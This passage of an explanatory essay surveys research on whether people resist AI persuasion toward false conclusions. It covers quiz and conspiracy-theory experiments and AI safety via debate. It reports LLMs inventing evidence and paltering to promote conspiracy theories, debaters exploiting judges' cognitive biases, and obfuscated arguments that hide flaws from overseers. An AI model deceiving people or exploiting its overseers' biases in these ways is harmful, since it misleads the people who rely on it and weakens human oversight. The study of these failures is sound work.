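|---|---|---|---|
| One adviser, right 80% of the time, repeats one judgment | 4 | 80% | 37% |
| The adviser is right only 70% of the time | 2.3 | 70% | 61% |
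| The adviser is right 90% of the time | 9 | 90% | 0% |
| The adviser is right 80% of the time but leans towards this answer | 2.7 | 73% | 55% |
| The adviser checks again before each repetition | 6.2 | 86% | 17% |
| Three independent advisers, each right 80% of the time, agree | 64 | 98% | None: the judge moved too little |

The obvious source of error is the adviser's accuracy, which takes more data to estimate than one might think. If an adviser got 40 of 50 test questions right, its true accuracy could plausibly be between 67% and 89%. The surplus share could then be anywhere from 68% down to 6%, a range so wide that it is nearly useless. With 400 right out of 500, the surplus share would lie between 47% and 27%. The test questions must also resemble the ones at issue, because an adviser that is excellent at spotting false statistics may be poor at judging whether a source is relevant.

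An overall accuracy figure can hide a bias. The adviser in the fourth row says "yes" 95% of the time when the right answer is yes, but also 35% of the time when it is no. If both kinds of question are equally common, the adviser is right 80% of the time. But it is only 2.7 times as likely to say "yes" when that is the right answer as when it is the wrong one. The reviewers' assistant favours thorough sourcing, so its advice to weigh sourcing heavily may be weaker evidence than its general record suggests.

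It is harder to find out whether repetitions are independent. In the fifth row, the adviser looks at the question afresh each time. It has a fixed misconception on 10% of questions, which rechecking won't remove, and makes random slips on another 10%, which it usually corrects on a second look. Three consistent answers then justify 86% confidence, and most of the apparent surplus disappears. A tester who wrongly assumed full independence, as in the last row, would conclude that the judge had been too cautious.

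For a process test, the benchmark should reflect what the judge could have known about the adviser, because a reason the judge didn't have can't explain the change. An adviser may be right 80% of the time without the judge knowing it. If the judge had no prior view of the adviser's ability and had seen it get eight of ten questions right, the judge should expect an accuracy of about 75%. That justifies multiplying the odds by 3, and the surplus share rises to 50%. A judge who knew nothing about the adviser but moved to 80% anyway would have reached the warranted figure by luck.

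*Repeating Statements Increases Source Credibility* (2025) reports that repeating statements also makes their source seem more credible. If the benchmark is based on the judges' own estimates of the adviser's accuracy, a judge swayed by repetition may give a high estimate, and the change in judgment will wrongly appear justified. The manager should take the accuracy figure from the adviser's actual record, or at least ask the judges about trust before the repetitions begin.

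A group's average can look right even when nobody in the group responded correctly. If half the group ignores the adviser and stays at 50% while the other half jumps to 94%, the average movement in log-odds is almost exactly the warranted 1.39. The calculation is best done for each person, over many questions, and with care near the ends of the scale, where small differences in probability are large in log-odds. A judge who writes 99% instead of 95% adds 1.65 units, more than the adviser's whole contribution.

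The benchmark is also harder to apply to the reviewers, because a rating of how much sourcing should count isn't a probability. In the four-group experiment, the assistant's recommendation raised these ratings by 10.5 points, and there is no formula for how many of those points its record would justify. The manager can instead apply the benchmark to the factual belief behind the ratings by showing reviewers pairs of summaries, with and without the assistant's opinion, and asking how likely the better-sourced one is to contain fewer errors. An editor can check the answers. If the assistant's opinion shifts the reviewers' answers much more than its accuracy justifies, they have probably also given it too much credit on the importance of sourcing.

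## Comparing persuasion toward true and false conclusions

Reviewers who ignore wording and repetition can still be persuaded by a bad argument. An older way to check for this is to give some people strong arguments for a conclusion and others weak arguments for the same conclusion, then see whether the strong ones persuade more. The psychologists Richard Petty and John Cacioppo used this method to test their elaboration likelihood model, in which people examine a message's arguments if they are motivated and able to think about it, and otherwise rely on cues such as the speaker's authority. Argument strength should therefore have the most effect on people who care about the question.

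The result depends on how researchers decide which arguments are strong. Petty and Cacioppo called a message strong if people had mostly favourable thoughts when they considered it. *A Normative And Empirical Approach* (2002) recounts Daniel O'Keefe's objection that this makes the prediction true by definition. If strong arguments failed to persuade careful readers, researchers would conclude that they had picked the wrong arguments. O'Keefe compared the finding to "Bachelors have been found to be unmarried." Similarly, Hahn (2020) argues in *Argument Quality in Real World Argumentation* that a pretest shows that some group found an argument strong, but not that the group was right.

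Petty and Cacioppo's strong arguments were better than their weak ones by an independent standard. They used 18 short arguments for making students pass a comprehensive exam before graduating. For *A Normative And Empirical Approach*, two judges checked each argument against a list of critical questions, such as whether there were other plausible explanations for the evidence. The answers were unfavourable 3% of the time for the strong arguments and 25% of the time for the weak ones. But participants in an earlier study by Areni and Lutz saw a difference only in how desirable the promised outcomes were, not in how likely the exam was to produce them. People could therefore favour the strong arguments simply because they describe more appealing outcomes, such as higher starting salaries rather than more anxious students.

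Researchers can avoid the circularity by weakening an argument according to criteria chosen in advance. For example, one argument credits the exam with a 34% rise in grades at a university. Researchers can weaken it by adding that the university also replaced all its lectures with tutorials in the same period, which could explain the rise instead. But an argument that meets every criterion may still support a false conclusion, and this method doesn't test whether people can tell when it does.

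### Assigning the conclusion at random

A more direct test uses questions with known answers. The researcher randomly tells each persuader to argue for the right answer or a wrong one, offers the same reward for success either way, and compares how far people move:

truth advantage = average movement toward true conclusions − average movement toward false conclusions

This comparison doesn't require anyone to grade the arguments. If the truth advantage is zero, the persuader can lead people to a false conclusion as easily as to a true one.

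Liu, Salvi and colleagues (2025) ran this test as an online quiz in *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why*. Their 888 quiz takers each answered ten two-choice questions and earned money for correct answers. Some worked alone, while others chatted with a persuader, either another participant or the LLM Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The persuader was randomly instructed to argue for the right or the wrong answer. Human persuaders earned money when the quiz taker chose the answer they had argued for.

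Quiz takers chose Claude's answer 88.6% of the time when it argued for the right one and 45.7% of the time when it argued for the wrong one. That looks like a truth advantage of 43 points. But people who worked alone got 70.2% of the answers right, so most would have chosen the right answer without any persuasion. The fair comparison is with this baseline:

| Who argued, and for which answer | Correct answers | Change from working alone | Odds of a correct answer |
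|---|---|---|---|
| Claude, right answer | 82.4% | +12.2 points | multiplied by 2.0 |
| Claude, wrong answer | 55.1% | −15.1 points | divided by 1.9 |
| Human, right answer | 78.0% | +7.8 points | multiplied by 1.5 |
| Human, wrong answer | 62.4% | −7.8 points | divided by 1.4 |

The comparison is rough because the accuracy figures don't correspond exactly to the rates of agreement, but the apparent truth advantage nearly disappears. In percentage points, Claude moved people slightly further toward wrong answers than toward correct ones, though Liu and colleagues point out that a baseline of 70% leaves less room for improvement than for decline. The odds of a correct answer, which partly allow for this, changed by almost the same factor in both directions. In a follow-up with another LLM, DeepSeek v3, persuasion toward correct answers multiplied those odds by about 1.7, and persuasion toward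 wrong answers divided them by about 2.2.

By one count, Claude was still more persuasive when it argued for the truth. Assuming nobody moved away from the answer it argued for, Claude won over about 41% of people who would have been wrong on their own, and 22% of those who would have been right. But people who already know an answer are hard to talk out of it, so true claims can win because they are familiar, even if listeners don't assess the arguments at all. To find out whether arguments for the truth are more convincing, a tester has to start with people who are equally unsure, or equally sure, of the true and false conclusions.

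### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

In *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*, Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) report four experiments with 3,996 Americans. Each participant named a conspiracy theory they were uncertain about, and the researchers kept only those who rated its truth between 25 and 75 on a 100-point scale. An AI system then argued for or against the theory. The earlier debunking studies had tested only arguments against. An automated fact-check rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true, so an argument for a theory was nearly always an argument for a false conclusion.

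In the first experiment, the AI was a version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed, and it had permission to invent evidence. Belief rose by 13.6 points when it argued for the theory and fell by 12.1 points when it argued against. The truth advantage was therefore about −1.5 points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4.0 to 1.0. The second experiment used ordinary GPT-4o with the same permission, and the safeguards made little difference. The fourth used newer models:

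| Experiment and AI system | Movement toward the theory | Movement away from it |
|---|---|---|
| 1: GPT-4o without safeguards | 13.6 | 12.1 |
| 2: ordinary GPT-4o | 11.9 | 12.9 |
| 3: GPT-4o told to use only accurate information | 4.6 | 11.0 |
| 4: Claude Opus 4.6 | 23.2 | 17.1 |
| 4: Gemini 3 Pro | 16.1 | 25.3 |
| 4: Grok 4 | 20.9 | 18.5 |

None of the experiments had a control group, because earlier studies had found almost no change in people who talked with an AI about something else. But even a small change of this kind would affect the comparison. If belief had risen by one point for an unrelated reason, that would have added a point to the 13.6 and taken a point off the 12.1.

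The averages also don't show that large shifts in belief were more often toward the truth. In the first experiment, 16% of participants moved at least 40 points when the AI argued against the theory, compared with 7% when it argued for it. The AI persuaded many people that a theory might have some merit, but more often got people to drop a theory almost entirely. People were also more cautious about what they would share than about what they believed. In the fourth experiment, the share of people willing to post in support of the theory fell by 23.9 percentage points after the AI argued against it. It rose by less than 9 points after Claude or Grok argued for it, and neither rise was statistically significant. Reviewers may also be more careful when they approve a summary than when they rate a standard, so their manager should compare both.

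An endorsement test would not have helped in the first experiment. Participants rated the arguments for the theory as stronger than the arguments against it (4.11 versus 3.84 out of 5), and their trust in AI rose more after the AI misled them. In a later analysis that pooled all the conversations in which the AI had followed its instructions, participants gave higher ratings to the AI that argued against the theory.

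The false beliefs were easy to correct. After the first experiment, the researchers told people who had heard the case for a theory that the AI had probably misled them, and in a second conversation an AI rebutted the false claims. Belief in the theory fell by 19.2 points, to about 6 points below where it had started. Removing the false evidence should only have returned people to their starting point, so the correction evidently also persuaded them against the theory. It isn't clear how much of the fall came from the rebuttals and how much from learning that the source was dishonest. The correction also came immediately, before people had lived with the new belief or repeated it to anyone, whereas the reviewers have worked under their new standard for three months.

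### Accurate statements that lead to a false conclusion

In the third experiment, the researchers told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments, whereas before it had been allowed to invent evidence. An automated fact-checker rated the accuracy of its claims in favour of the theories at 85.6 out of 100 on average, up from 67.5. Its arguments for the theories now raised belief by only 4.6 points, while its arguments against them lowered belief by 11.0. The participants were recruited separately from those in the second experiment and were about eleven years younger on average, so the instruction may not explain the whole change. But the arguments against the theories worked about as well as before, which suggests that the new participants weren't simply harder to persuade.

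Even in the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims, the AI's arguments for a theory raised belief in it by 10.7 points in the first experiment, 11.5 in the second and 5.1 in the third. Costello and colleagues call this paltering, using true statements to create a false impression. The AI could select suggestive facts, leave out their context, or place two facts side by side so that they seemed connected. The accuracy of individual statements is therefore a poor guide to whether the conclusion is true.

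Hahn's account of argument quality helps explain why. She measures the strength of an argument by its diagnosticity, meaning how much more likely the evidence would be if the claim were true than if it were false. For example, the statement that a drug has shown no side effects in clinical trials is good evidence of safety if researchers have run ten trials, but worthless if they have run none, because then it would be true whether or not the drug was safe.

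An assistant could also produce the selective list of incorrect, poorly sourced summaries even if the well-sourced ones contained twice as many errors. The manager therefore can't tell from the list which kind is more reliable, and should ask for the error rates of both.

### Confidence, conversation and feedback

The conspiracy experiments left out people who were already sure. Jones, Wong and colleagues included such people in four experiments on questions with known answers (*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, 2026). For example, if a sourdough starter doubles in size every day for ten days, on which day is it half its final size? The answer is day 9, though day 5 may be tempting. Participants answered 30 such questions, got about half right, and then consulted an advisor on five.

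The first four consultations gave the advisor a record. A helpful advisor argued for the right answer every time, and an unhelpful one argued for the wrong answer every time. The fifth consultation measured how much people relied on the advisor by then. In the third experiment, with 420 students, the last question was the one each student had answered correctly with the most confidence, 95% on average. The AI always argued for the wrong answer. Some students had a conversation with it, while others saw only a one-line hint naming an answer. Some learned the right answer after each question, while others got no feedback. These are the shares who ended up choosing the AI's wrong answer:

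| | After a helpful record | After an unhelpful record |
|---|---|---|
| Conversation, with feedback | 67% | 21% |
| Conversation, without feedback | 38% | 48% |
| Hint, with feedback | 25% | 6% |
| Hint, without feedback | 19% | 16% |

The students learned which AI to trust when they received feedback. Without it, they relied on the unhelpful AI at least as much as on the helpful one, and the difference between 38% and 48% could be due to chance. Liu and colleagues did find some learning during their quiz, where Claude's success in arguing for wrong answers fell by about 1.6 points per question. But in Jones and colleagues' experiment, students who had resisted an unhelpful AI's false claims became more sceptical of the AI itself only if feedback confirmed that it had been wrong.

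Much of the reliance behind the 67% was reasonable, though it may look like gullibility. Across the experiments, people were wrong on 45% of the answers they gave with at least 90% confidence, so the odds that such an answer was right were only 1.2 to 1. Someone with no prior view of an advisor who sees it get four out of four questions right should expect an accuracy of about 83%, or odds of 5 to 1. It therefore made sense for the students to defer, but they still gave up a correct answer because the advisor changed its behaviour once they trusted it.

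Because the AI was always wrong on the last question, these figures can't show a truth advantage. In the fourth experiment, participants were equally likely to have got the last question right or wrong, and the advisor always disagreed with them. Their average confidence in their answers was about 90%. Human advisors persuaded participants 65% of the time when arguing for the truth and 33% when arguing for a falsehood. For the LLM, GPT-5, the figures were 78% and 63%, a gap that fell just short of statistical significance. The experiment was too small to establish whether the truth advantage was larger for humans.

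Jones and colleagues combined the LLM conversations from all four experiments and estimated a truth advantage of about 1 percentage point for people who were 50% confident in their first answer and 17 percentage points for people who were 90% confident. The advantage grew almost entirely because confident people were harder to persuade when their first answer was right. Their chance of switching fell from 82% to 60% as confidence rose, while for people whose first answer was wrong it fell only from 83% to 77%. People who were confident and right presumably knew something that helped them recognize a false argument.

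The conversations seem to have exposed weaknesses in the false answers. In the first four consultations of the third experiment, among students who received no feedback and whose answer differed from the AI's, 81% accepted true answers after a conversation and 48% accepted false ones. Students who saw only a hint accepted 25% of the true answers and 32% of the false ones. Familiarity with the true answer can't fully explain the gap after conversations, because it should also have made students who saw a hint more likely to accept true answers.

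The reviewers are unlikely to benefit from this, because few can be sure how much weight to give sourcing and nobody tells them after each summary whether their standard was right.

### Did the persuaders try equally hard?

A truth advantage can also arise because the persuader argues badly for false conclusions. Some people find it hard to defend what they don't believe. When Jones and colleagues made human advisors argue against their own first answer, the advisors succeeded 74% of the time if the assigned answer was true and 26% if it was false. When the assigned answer matched their own, the rates were 56% and 43%, a much smaller gap.

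AI systems told to argue for a false conclusion sometimes refuse or give up. When GPT-4o had to use accurate information, it declined to argue for the conspiracy theory in about 15% of conversations, often arguing against it instead, and belief in those conversations fell by 14.4 points. Comparing only conversations in which the AI followed its instructions, or would have followed them if asked to promote the theory, reduces the truth advantage from 6.4 points to 3.1. GPT-5.2, a fourth model that Costello and colleagues included in their last experiment, followed the instruction to promote a theory only 21% of the time, and belief fell by 14 points on average.

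The manager should include these conversations when measuring what this assistant does to reviewers, because its refusals protect them. To measure how well reviewers themselves resist false conclusions, the manager should exclude the conversations, since another assistant might not refuse. But exclusion can also remove cases where a reviewer successfully argued against a false conclusion. In Jones and colleagues' experiments, LLMs abandoned their position in 8% of the conversations where it was false and in only one of 1,467 where it was true. On the sourdough question, LLMs with the wrong answer abandoned it 54% of the time. Participants' objections may have forced some of these retreats.

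An AI system may also argue better for whatever it would have answered without instructions. Since that answer is usually the truth on questions like these, a truth advantage could be an advantage for the system's own opinion. The human advisors provide some evidence against this. When they argued for the truth, they succeeded about equally often whether their first answer had been wrong (57%) or right (55%). The reviewers' assistant is more worrying because it is known to favour thorough sourcing. If the better standard in a test is also the one the assistant favours, the manager can't tell whether that standard had an advantage because it was better or because the assistant favoured it.

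### Two standards for the reviewers

The manager can run the test with new reviewers. Suppose one standard is whether each source supports its claim, and another is the number of references. An editor applies both to the anchor summaries and finds that the first catches more planted errors. The assistant then argues as hard as it can for one standard, chosen at random for each reviewer. Reviewers rate how much that standard should count, from 0 to 100, before and after the argument. Compared with a control group that reads an unrelated passage, their ratings rise by 14 points for the standard that catches more errors and 12 points for the one that catches fewer, so the truth advantage is 2 points.

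If movements have a standard deviation of 15 points, as in the earlier examples, about 61% of reviewers would move at least 10 points toward the better standard, and about 55% would move that far toward the worse one. Suppose the manager doesn't know which of two standards is better, and learns only that a reviewer has moved at least 10 points toward one of them. By the odds formula for truth-tracking, this multiplies the odds that that standard is the better one by 61 ÷ 55, or about 1.1. A manager who had thought both standards equally likely to be better should now be about 52% confident in the one the reviewer moved toward.

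Even if the four-group experiment had shown that arguments caused all of the movement, the reviewers' agreement would mostly show which standard the assistant had argued for. The assistant can find convincing arguments for either standard, so the reviewers would have moved almost as far toward the worse one if it had argued for that instead. If it chose its standard after honestly checking which one catches more errors, the result may well be good, but the reviewers have added little protection. A second assistant arguing the other side might add some.

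The 2-point gap is also hard to measure. With 100 reviewers for each standard, its 95% confidence interval would run from about −2 to 6, and the manager would need nearly 900 for each to have an 80% chance of detecting it. Even with more reviewers, testing only one pair of standards would be a problem, because one may be easier to argue for. Conspiracy theories differed in this way. Costello and colleagues estimated that the total distance between people who heard the case for a theory and people who heard the case against it was 38.7 points for the claim that 9/11 was an inside job, but only 18.3 for a cover-up at Area 51. The manager should therefore test many pairs, including some in which the assistant favours the worse standard.

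A large gap would not be conclusive either, because reviewers may have learned in training that counting references is bad practice, and so resist it whatever the assistant argues. To check this, another group could be given only the name and description of each standard, with no arguments. If the gap between the better and worse standards is just as large in that group, the reviewers are probably relying on what they already believed.

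A stronger design keeps the conclusion the same and changes whether it is true, as Trouche and colleagues did with the Linda puzzle. The editor can prepare two collections of summaries, one in which the well-sourced summaries contain fewer errors and one in which they contain more. Reviewers can inspect a sample from one collection while the assistant argues that sourcing should count heavily in that collection. The conclusion is equally familiar in both cases, and the assistant favours it just as much. If reviewers accept it much more often where it is true, they must be responding to something in the evidence or in how well the assistant can defend its claim. If they accept it equally often in both cases, the assistant's arguments have moved them regardless of the facts in the sample.

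## Whether debate lets the better argument win

In the invented test of two standards, a single assistant moved reviewers almost as far toward the worse standard as toward the better one. Debate adds an opponent with the same abilities and the opposite assignment. If both sides are equally good at flattering the judge, repeating themselves and sounding confident, these tactics should cancel out, so that the verdict depends on the arguments and debate has a built-in process test.

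Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed debate as a training method in *AI safety via debate*. Two AI systems each answer the same question, then take turns making statements to a human judge, who picks the winner. The developer trains each system to win as often as it can. After training, a system can answer questions without debating, so the judge's verdicts matter mainly as a training signal.

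The proposal rests on the claim that "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which one AI system, the author, has written a large change to a program and another, the critic, looks for faults. The critic claims that a function returns a wrong value. The author traces the function step by step, and the critic objects to one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The author cites the library's documentation, and the critic replies that the company runs a different version. The judge now only has to check the version number, without having to understand the whole program.

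This requires less of the judge than reviewing the program would, but the judge must still recognise a refutation and give it enough weight. In the original proposal, the judge would automatically vote against any debater caught in a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) dropped that rule in its experiments. Without it, a debater caught lying can still win if the judge finds the rest of its case appealing enough.

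### When the rhetoric cancels out

A simple invented model shows what equal skill can and cannot achieve:

log-odds that the honest side wins = t + s − b

Here t is the advantage of truth in a debate, the counterpart of the truth advantage measured with a single persuader. The honest side's rhetorical skill minus the other side's is s, and the judge's bias against the true answer is b. Log-odds of x correspond to a probability of 1 ÷ (1 + e⁻ˣ).

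| Situation | t | s | b | Honest side wins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equal skill, no bias | 1 | 0 | 0 | 73% |
| The dishonest side is more skilled | 1 | −1 | 0 | 50% |
| Equal skill, bias against the true answer | 1 | 0 | 1.5 | 38% |
| Equal skill, bias toward the true answer | 1 | 0 | −1.5 | 92% |

If both sides are equally skilled, s is zero, whatever their level of skill. But equal skill doesn't remove b, because b is the judge's own bias towards one of the answers.

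Suppose the 40 reviewers have come to treat a long reference list as a sign of accuracy, with a bias of 1.5. Two AI systems debate whether an anchor summary contains a planted error. If a flawed summary has a long list, the side defending it can point to the list, while the honest side has nothing similar and wins 38% of the debates. If a flawed summary has few references, the same bias helps the honest side, which wins 92%. With equal numbers of both kinds of summary, the reviewers are right 65% of the time.

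That average doesn't show the effect on training. A system that can choose which verdict to defend will learn to call well-referenced summaries sound even when they are flawed, because this wins 62% of the debates about them. So it makes sense to judge a debate design by the accuracy of its most persuasive answer, as *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (Kovařík and Carey, 2019) does. In this example, that answer is right only half the time. A careless judge does less damage than a biased one. If an unbiased reviewer decided one debate in five by tossing a coin, the honest side's share would fall from 73% to 68%, but honesty would still be the better strategy for every summary.

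The manager can estimate the terms by running debates about anchors. The log-odds were −0.5 for flawed summaries with long lists and 2.5 for those with short lists. Their average, 1, is the advantage of truth, and half their difference, 1.5, is the bias. Having the two systems swap sides and argue again shows whether one is more skilled.

Real debates may not follow the formula. More skilled debaters may be better at exposing errors, which would raise t, or at finding the judge's weak points, which would raise b.

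### How human judges have done

In the earliest experiments with human judges, debates of one or two turns did not significantly help people answer questions about long stories. Longer debates were more successful in studies by Michael and colleagues and later by Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024), in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*. In these studies, only the debaters could read the stories. Judges did better with debate than with consultancy, in which a single adviser argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Khan and colleagues also found that making the debaters more persuasive made the judges more accurate, so skill seems to have favored the correct answer in that setting.

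Those judges couldn't see the text, so they had much to gain from the debaters' quotations. When debaters have no private information, the benefit is less reliable. Kenton and colleagues found in 2024 that LLM judges did not consistently do better with debate than answering alone. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026), in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models*, found that debate helped only when the debaters were better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones.

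Rahman, Issaka and colleagues (2025), in *AI Debate Aids Assessment of Controversial Claims*, tested debate on a topic on which many judges would be biased. They asked people with either mainstream or sceptical views on COVID-19 to judge factual claims about it. Accuracy rose from 63.2% to 70.1% after a debate, and fell from 61.4% to 60.0% after a consultancy. So debate can help even when people begin with strong opinions.

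In *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not*, Carro, Mester and colleagues (2026) tested people on unfamiliar scientific and technological subjects, such as the history of supersonic aircraft. Each person chose between a true and a false statement, read a debate between two copies of Claude Opus 4.5, and chose again. Accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a statistically significant gain. With a consultant instead of a debate, accuracy went from 51.3% to 48.8%.

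This is evidence that debate changed people's answers for the better, but the effect may be smaller than it looks. The debate group started below the 50% expected from guessing, so even people who guessed again would have improved. The percentages imply that about 92 people judged debates and 80 heard a consultant. With groups of that size, 57.6% is not clearly above chance, and the final gap of about 9 points between the groups has a 95% confidence interval of roughly −6 to 24 points.

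Carro and colleagues also showed some people a debate on one question and then asked them a related one. Someone who had followed the argument should be able to apply it to the related question, while someone who had only picked a winner might not. Accuracy on the related question was 58.4%, close to accuracy on the debated question, but again not clearly better than guessing.

#### Giving one side a rhetorical advantage

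*AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases* (Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues, 2026) isolated the effect of rhetoric, which none of these experiments did. It used debates about detective stories, in which one LLM accused the real culprit and another accused an innocent suspect. The researchers then rewrote one side's later speeches to exploit a known weakness in human judgment, by putting favourable information first, adding length, using professional-sounding jargon or including logical fallacies. They left the other side's speeches unchanged. Each of 369 people read one debate and named the suspect they thought was guilty, with a bonus for being right.

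The rewriting moved verdicts 8.6 percentage points toward the side that received it, with an interval from 2.9 to 14.2. In the model, a shift of that size from an even contest corresponds to a rhetorical advantage (s) of about 0.35. All four tactics seemed to help, but the study was too small to confirm the effect of any one. Liu and colleagues kept only rewrites that changed the verdict of at least one of six LLM judges and moved none the other way, so ordinary rhetoric may have a smaller effect.

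This result shows that an opponent's chance to reply is not enough to neutralise the tactics. Only one side had the help, so the result does not show that debate fails when both sides are equally skilled. If both had used the same tactics equally well, the effects might have cancelled out.

The honest side had little advantage in these debates. People were right 63% of the time when it spoke first and 41% when it spoke second. Averaging the two figures in log-odds gives an advantage for the truth of about 0.08. The researchers had made the task hard by pairing the culprit with the innocent suspect whom earlier readers had found most suspicious. Speaking first appears to have mattered much more than being right, but each of the four stories had a fixed speaking order, so the honest side may have had easier cases in the two stories where it went first.

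Judges who correctly identified which side had used the tactics chose that side 48% of the time, compared with 63% for the other judges. Noticing the tactics may have protected them. But they answered the question about bias after giving their verdict, and people may find it easier to see bias in a side they have already rejected.

The LLMs were told to use these tactics, so the study doesn't show whether systems would learn them if rewarded for winning. In *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026) trained debaters with a weaker AI model as the judge. They think debaters will exploit the judge by default unless the rules restrict them. Limiting each speech to 150 words prevented this in their experiments, but it also leaves the critic less room to explain a subtle error. A manager who tests debate with untrained systems may therefore underestimate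 how much they will exploit the judge's biases after training.

### Flaws that neither side can find

An unbiased judge can still fail, because the honest side may be unable to produce a refutation. In *Debate update*, Barnes and Christiano found this problem in debates between people about physics questions. A dishonest debater could often build what they call an obfuscated argument, a long argument with a fatal error that neither side could locate.

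They illustrate it with RSA-2048, a very large number. Fast mathematical tests show that it is a product of smaller numbers, but finding those numbers would take far too much computation. The dishonest debater claims it has no factors and offers two statements as proof: it has no prime factor below some number X, and none above X. The honest debater knows at least one statement is false but can't say which without finding a factor. The dishonest debater can likewise insist that the honest side's proof must contain a mistake somewhere.

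Barnes and Christiano don't think this example would defeat a debate, since the judge might learn that finding factors is much harder than checking the honest proof. They found no such clue in the physics debates. The dishonest debater could assume a claim that sounded relevant and had about an even chance of being true, then repeat this until the false claims together supported the wrong answer. Honest arguments also relied on many steps, and the judge sometimes needed to be at least 99% sure of a step to favour the honest side.

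Spot checks don't help much. If an argument has 1,000 steps and one of them is false, a judge who checks 20 at random has a 2% chance of finding it. In the model, obfuscation almost eliminates the advantage of truth. This is also why a judge can be moved by reasons without tracking the truth. The judge in the model follows the argument and ignores the rhetoric, but has no way of knowing which side is right.

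#### The prover-estimator reply

Brown-Cohen and colleagues changed the rules so that the critic no longer has to find the flaw. One system, Alice, breaks her argument into smaller claims, and the other, Bob, only assigns each claim a probability. Alice must then pick one of his probabilities and challenge it as too high or too low, and the debate continues on that claim. If neither side can find a fault, Bob wins.

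In the RSA-2048 example, Bob could give each of the two statements a probability of 50%. Alice would have to say which probability is too low, but she doesn't know where the factors are either. If she instead had an honest proof and Bob gave one of its steps a low probability, she could choose that step and show that it holds.

The paper proves that an honest Alice can win if she has a suitable argument. The argument must be stable, meaning that small changes in the probabilities of its parts don't overturn the conclusion. The paper also proves that an honest Bob can win on average against a dishonest Alice without much more computation than she uses. To see why stability matters, suppose an argument has 100 independent steps that must all hold. If each step is 99% likely instead of certain, the chance that they all hold is only 37%, so Bob can defeat a correct argument by slightly doubting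 every step. An argument that would survive the failure of several steps, such as one resting on many overlapping tests of a program, is much less vulnerable to this.

Alice may be unable to find a stable argument for some true conclusions. The protocol then rejects her case, which makes the protocol less useful but does not lead the judge to accept a falsehood. Stability is hard to define correctly. An earlier version of the paper defined it wrongly, which introduced an error into the main theorem, and three of the authors later corrected it.

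The proof assumes that the human judge correctly answers the small questions at the end of a debate. It therefore addresses flaws that neither debater can find, but not the judge's bias.

### Errors that judges share

*An alignment safety case sketch based on debate* (Buhl, Pfau and colleagues, 2025) examines what a developer would have to show before relying on debate. A safety case is a structured argument that a system is safe in a particular setting. The system here is an AI that does research inside an AI company and learns honesty through debate. One condition, "good human input", is that the human judgments used in training, or an AI model's imitation of them, reward correct answers reliably enough.

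Buhl, Geoffrey Irving and colleagues expect random mistakes to average out during training. They worry about systematic mistakes, such as a tendency to believe a certain kind of false claim, because a debater can learn to rely on them. They expect good human input to be one of the hardest conditions to meet.

They suggest running trial debates in areas such as mathematics, where researchers can compare the verdicts with known answers. However, judges who do well in mathematics may do badly on other questions. On those questions, researchers can still check for known biases, but some biases may be unknown. Developers could reduce errors by giving judges better tools, choosing the number and type of judges more carefully, or, if they know which kinds of claims people tend to get wrong, letting debaters block those claims.

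Irving has also suggested using several judges. When Carro and colleagues weighted each person's vote by confidence, human accuracy rose from 45.8% before the debate to 65.3% after it, the best result of any method they tried. Accuracy did not improve when people discussed the debate among themselves; it was 63.0% before the discussion and 62.2% after it.

Voting helps when reviewers make different mistakes. If seven reviewers judge independently and each is right 73% of the time, the majority is right 91% of the time. But if a shared bias leaves each right only 38% of the time, the majority is right just 25% of the time. The 40 reviewers learned from the same assistant, so they may well share its preference for long reference lists. Adding reviewers who have never used the assistant would help more than adding others from the original team.

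Buhl and colleagues limit their proposal to research questions that don't involve value judgments. The reviewers can debate whether a summary contains an error, and the manager can check the verdict. A debate about how much sourcing should count is harder to learn from. It may raise considerations that one assistant would have left out, but when the reviewers pick a winner, there is no answer key to show whether they followed the better argument or the standard they already held.

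### Comparing debate with plain deference

Judges can also become more accurate without evaluating any arguments, if they accept what a capable AI system tells them. In an influential 2022 study, Bowman and colleagues found that people who talked with a language model answered difficult questions better than either the people or the model alone. The participants reported cross-examining the model, which sounded like successful oversight. In *Confirmation Bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2026) argue that part of this result may instead be explained by people accepting the model's answers.

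Recchia and colleagues reanalysed the transcripts. On questions of factual knowledge, people who answered correctly exchanged fewer messages with the model (an average of 4.5, against 5.6 for those who answered incorrectly), and accuracy was highest when people sent none. This suggests that people answered on their own when they knew the answer and otherwise accepted the model's.

Such a strategy can be more accurate than either the person or the model alone. Suppose a person knows 40% of the answers and recognises which ones, and the model is right on 75% of questions, both overall and among those the person doesn't know. Together they get 40% + 60% × 75% = 85%, without the person ever catching a mistake by examining the model's reasoning. The transcripts don't prove that this happened, since harder questions probably led to both longer conversations and more errors. Conversation length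 made no significant difference on questions about long stories, which people had too little time to read and so could rarely know the answers to themselves.

Recchia and colleagues ran an experiment with 106 freelancers, who each answered 48 two-choice questions about contract law, evidence law, surgery and Lojban, an invented language. Participants gave a probability for each answer, saw GPT-4's answer, and gave their probabilities again. They then researched the question online for about 20 minutes before giving their final probabilities. They knew GPT-4 was usually but not always right. Half of them also received research questions that GPT-4 had written to help people check its answer.

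After the research, people were more confident in GPT-4's answer than before, even when it was wrong, though their confidence rose less for wrong answers than for right ones. Some said they had found nothing to contradict the AI and took this as support for its answer. That can be reasonable if a search would probably have turned up a mistake, but these searches often failed to find mistakes. When GPT-4 was wrong, experts judged that only 39% of its research questions were likely to lead a non-expert toward the right answer.

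Participants ended up with 74% of the answers right, or 73% if they had the research questions. GPT-4 was right on 75%, so people who had copied its answers without doing any research would have scored at least as well.

This experiment did not include debate, but a preliminary one with 192 people did. Participants who saw single-turn debates scored 73%, compared with 69% for those who only talked with the model and 75% for the model alone. Recchia and colleagues did not test debates of several turns, so their results provide little evidence about whether an opponent who could reply would have exposed the errors.

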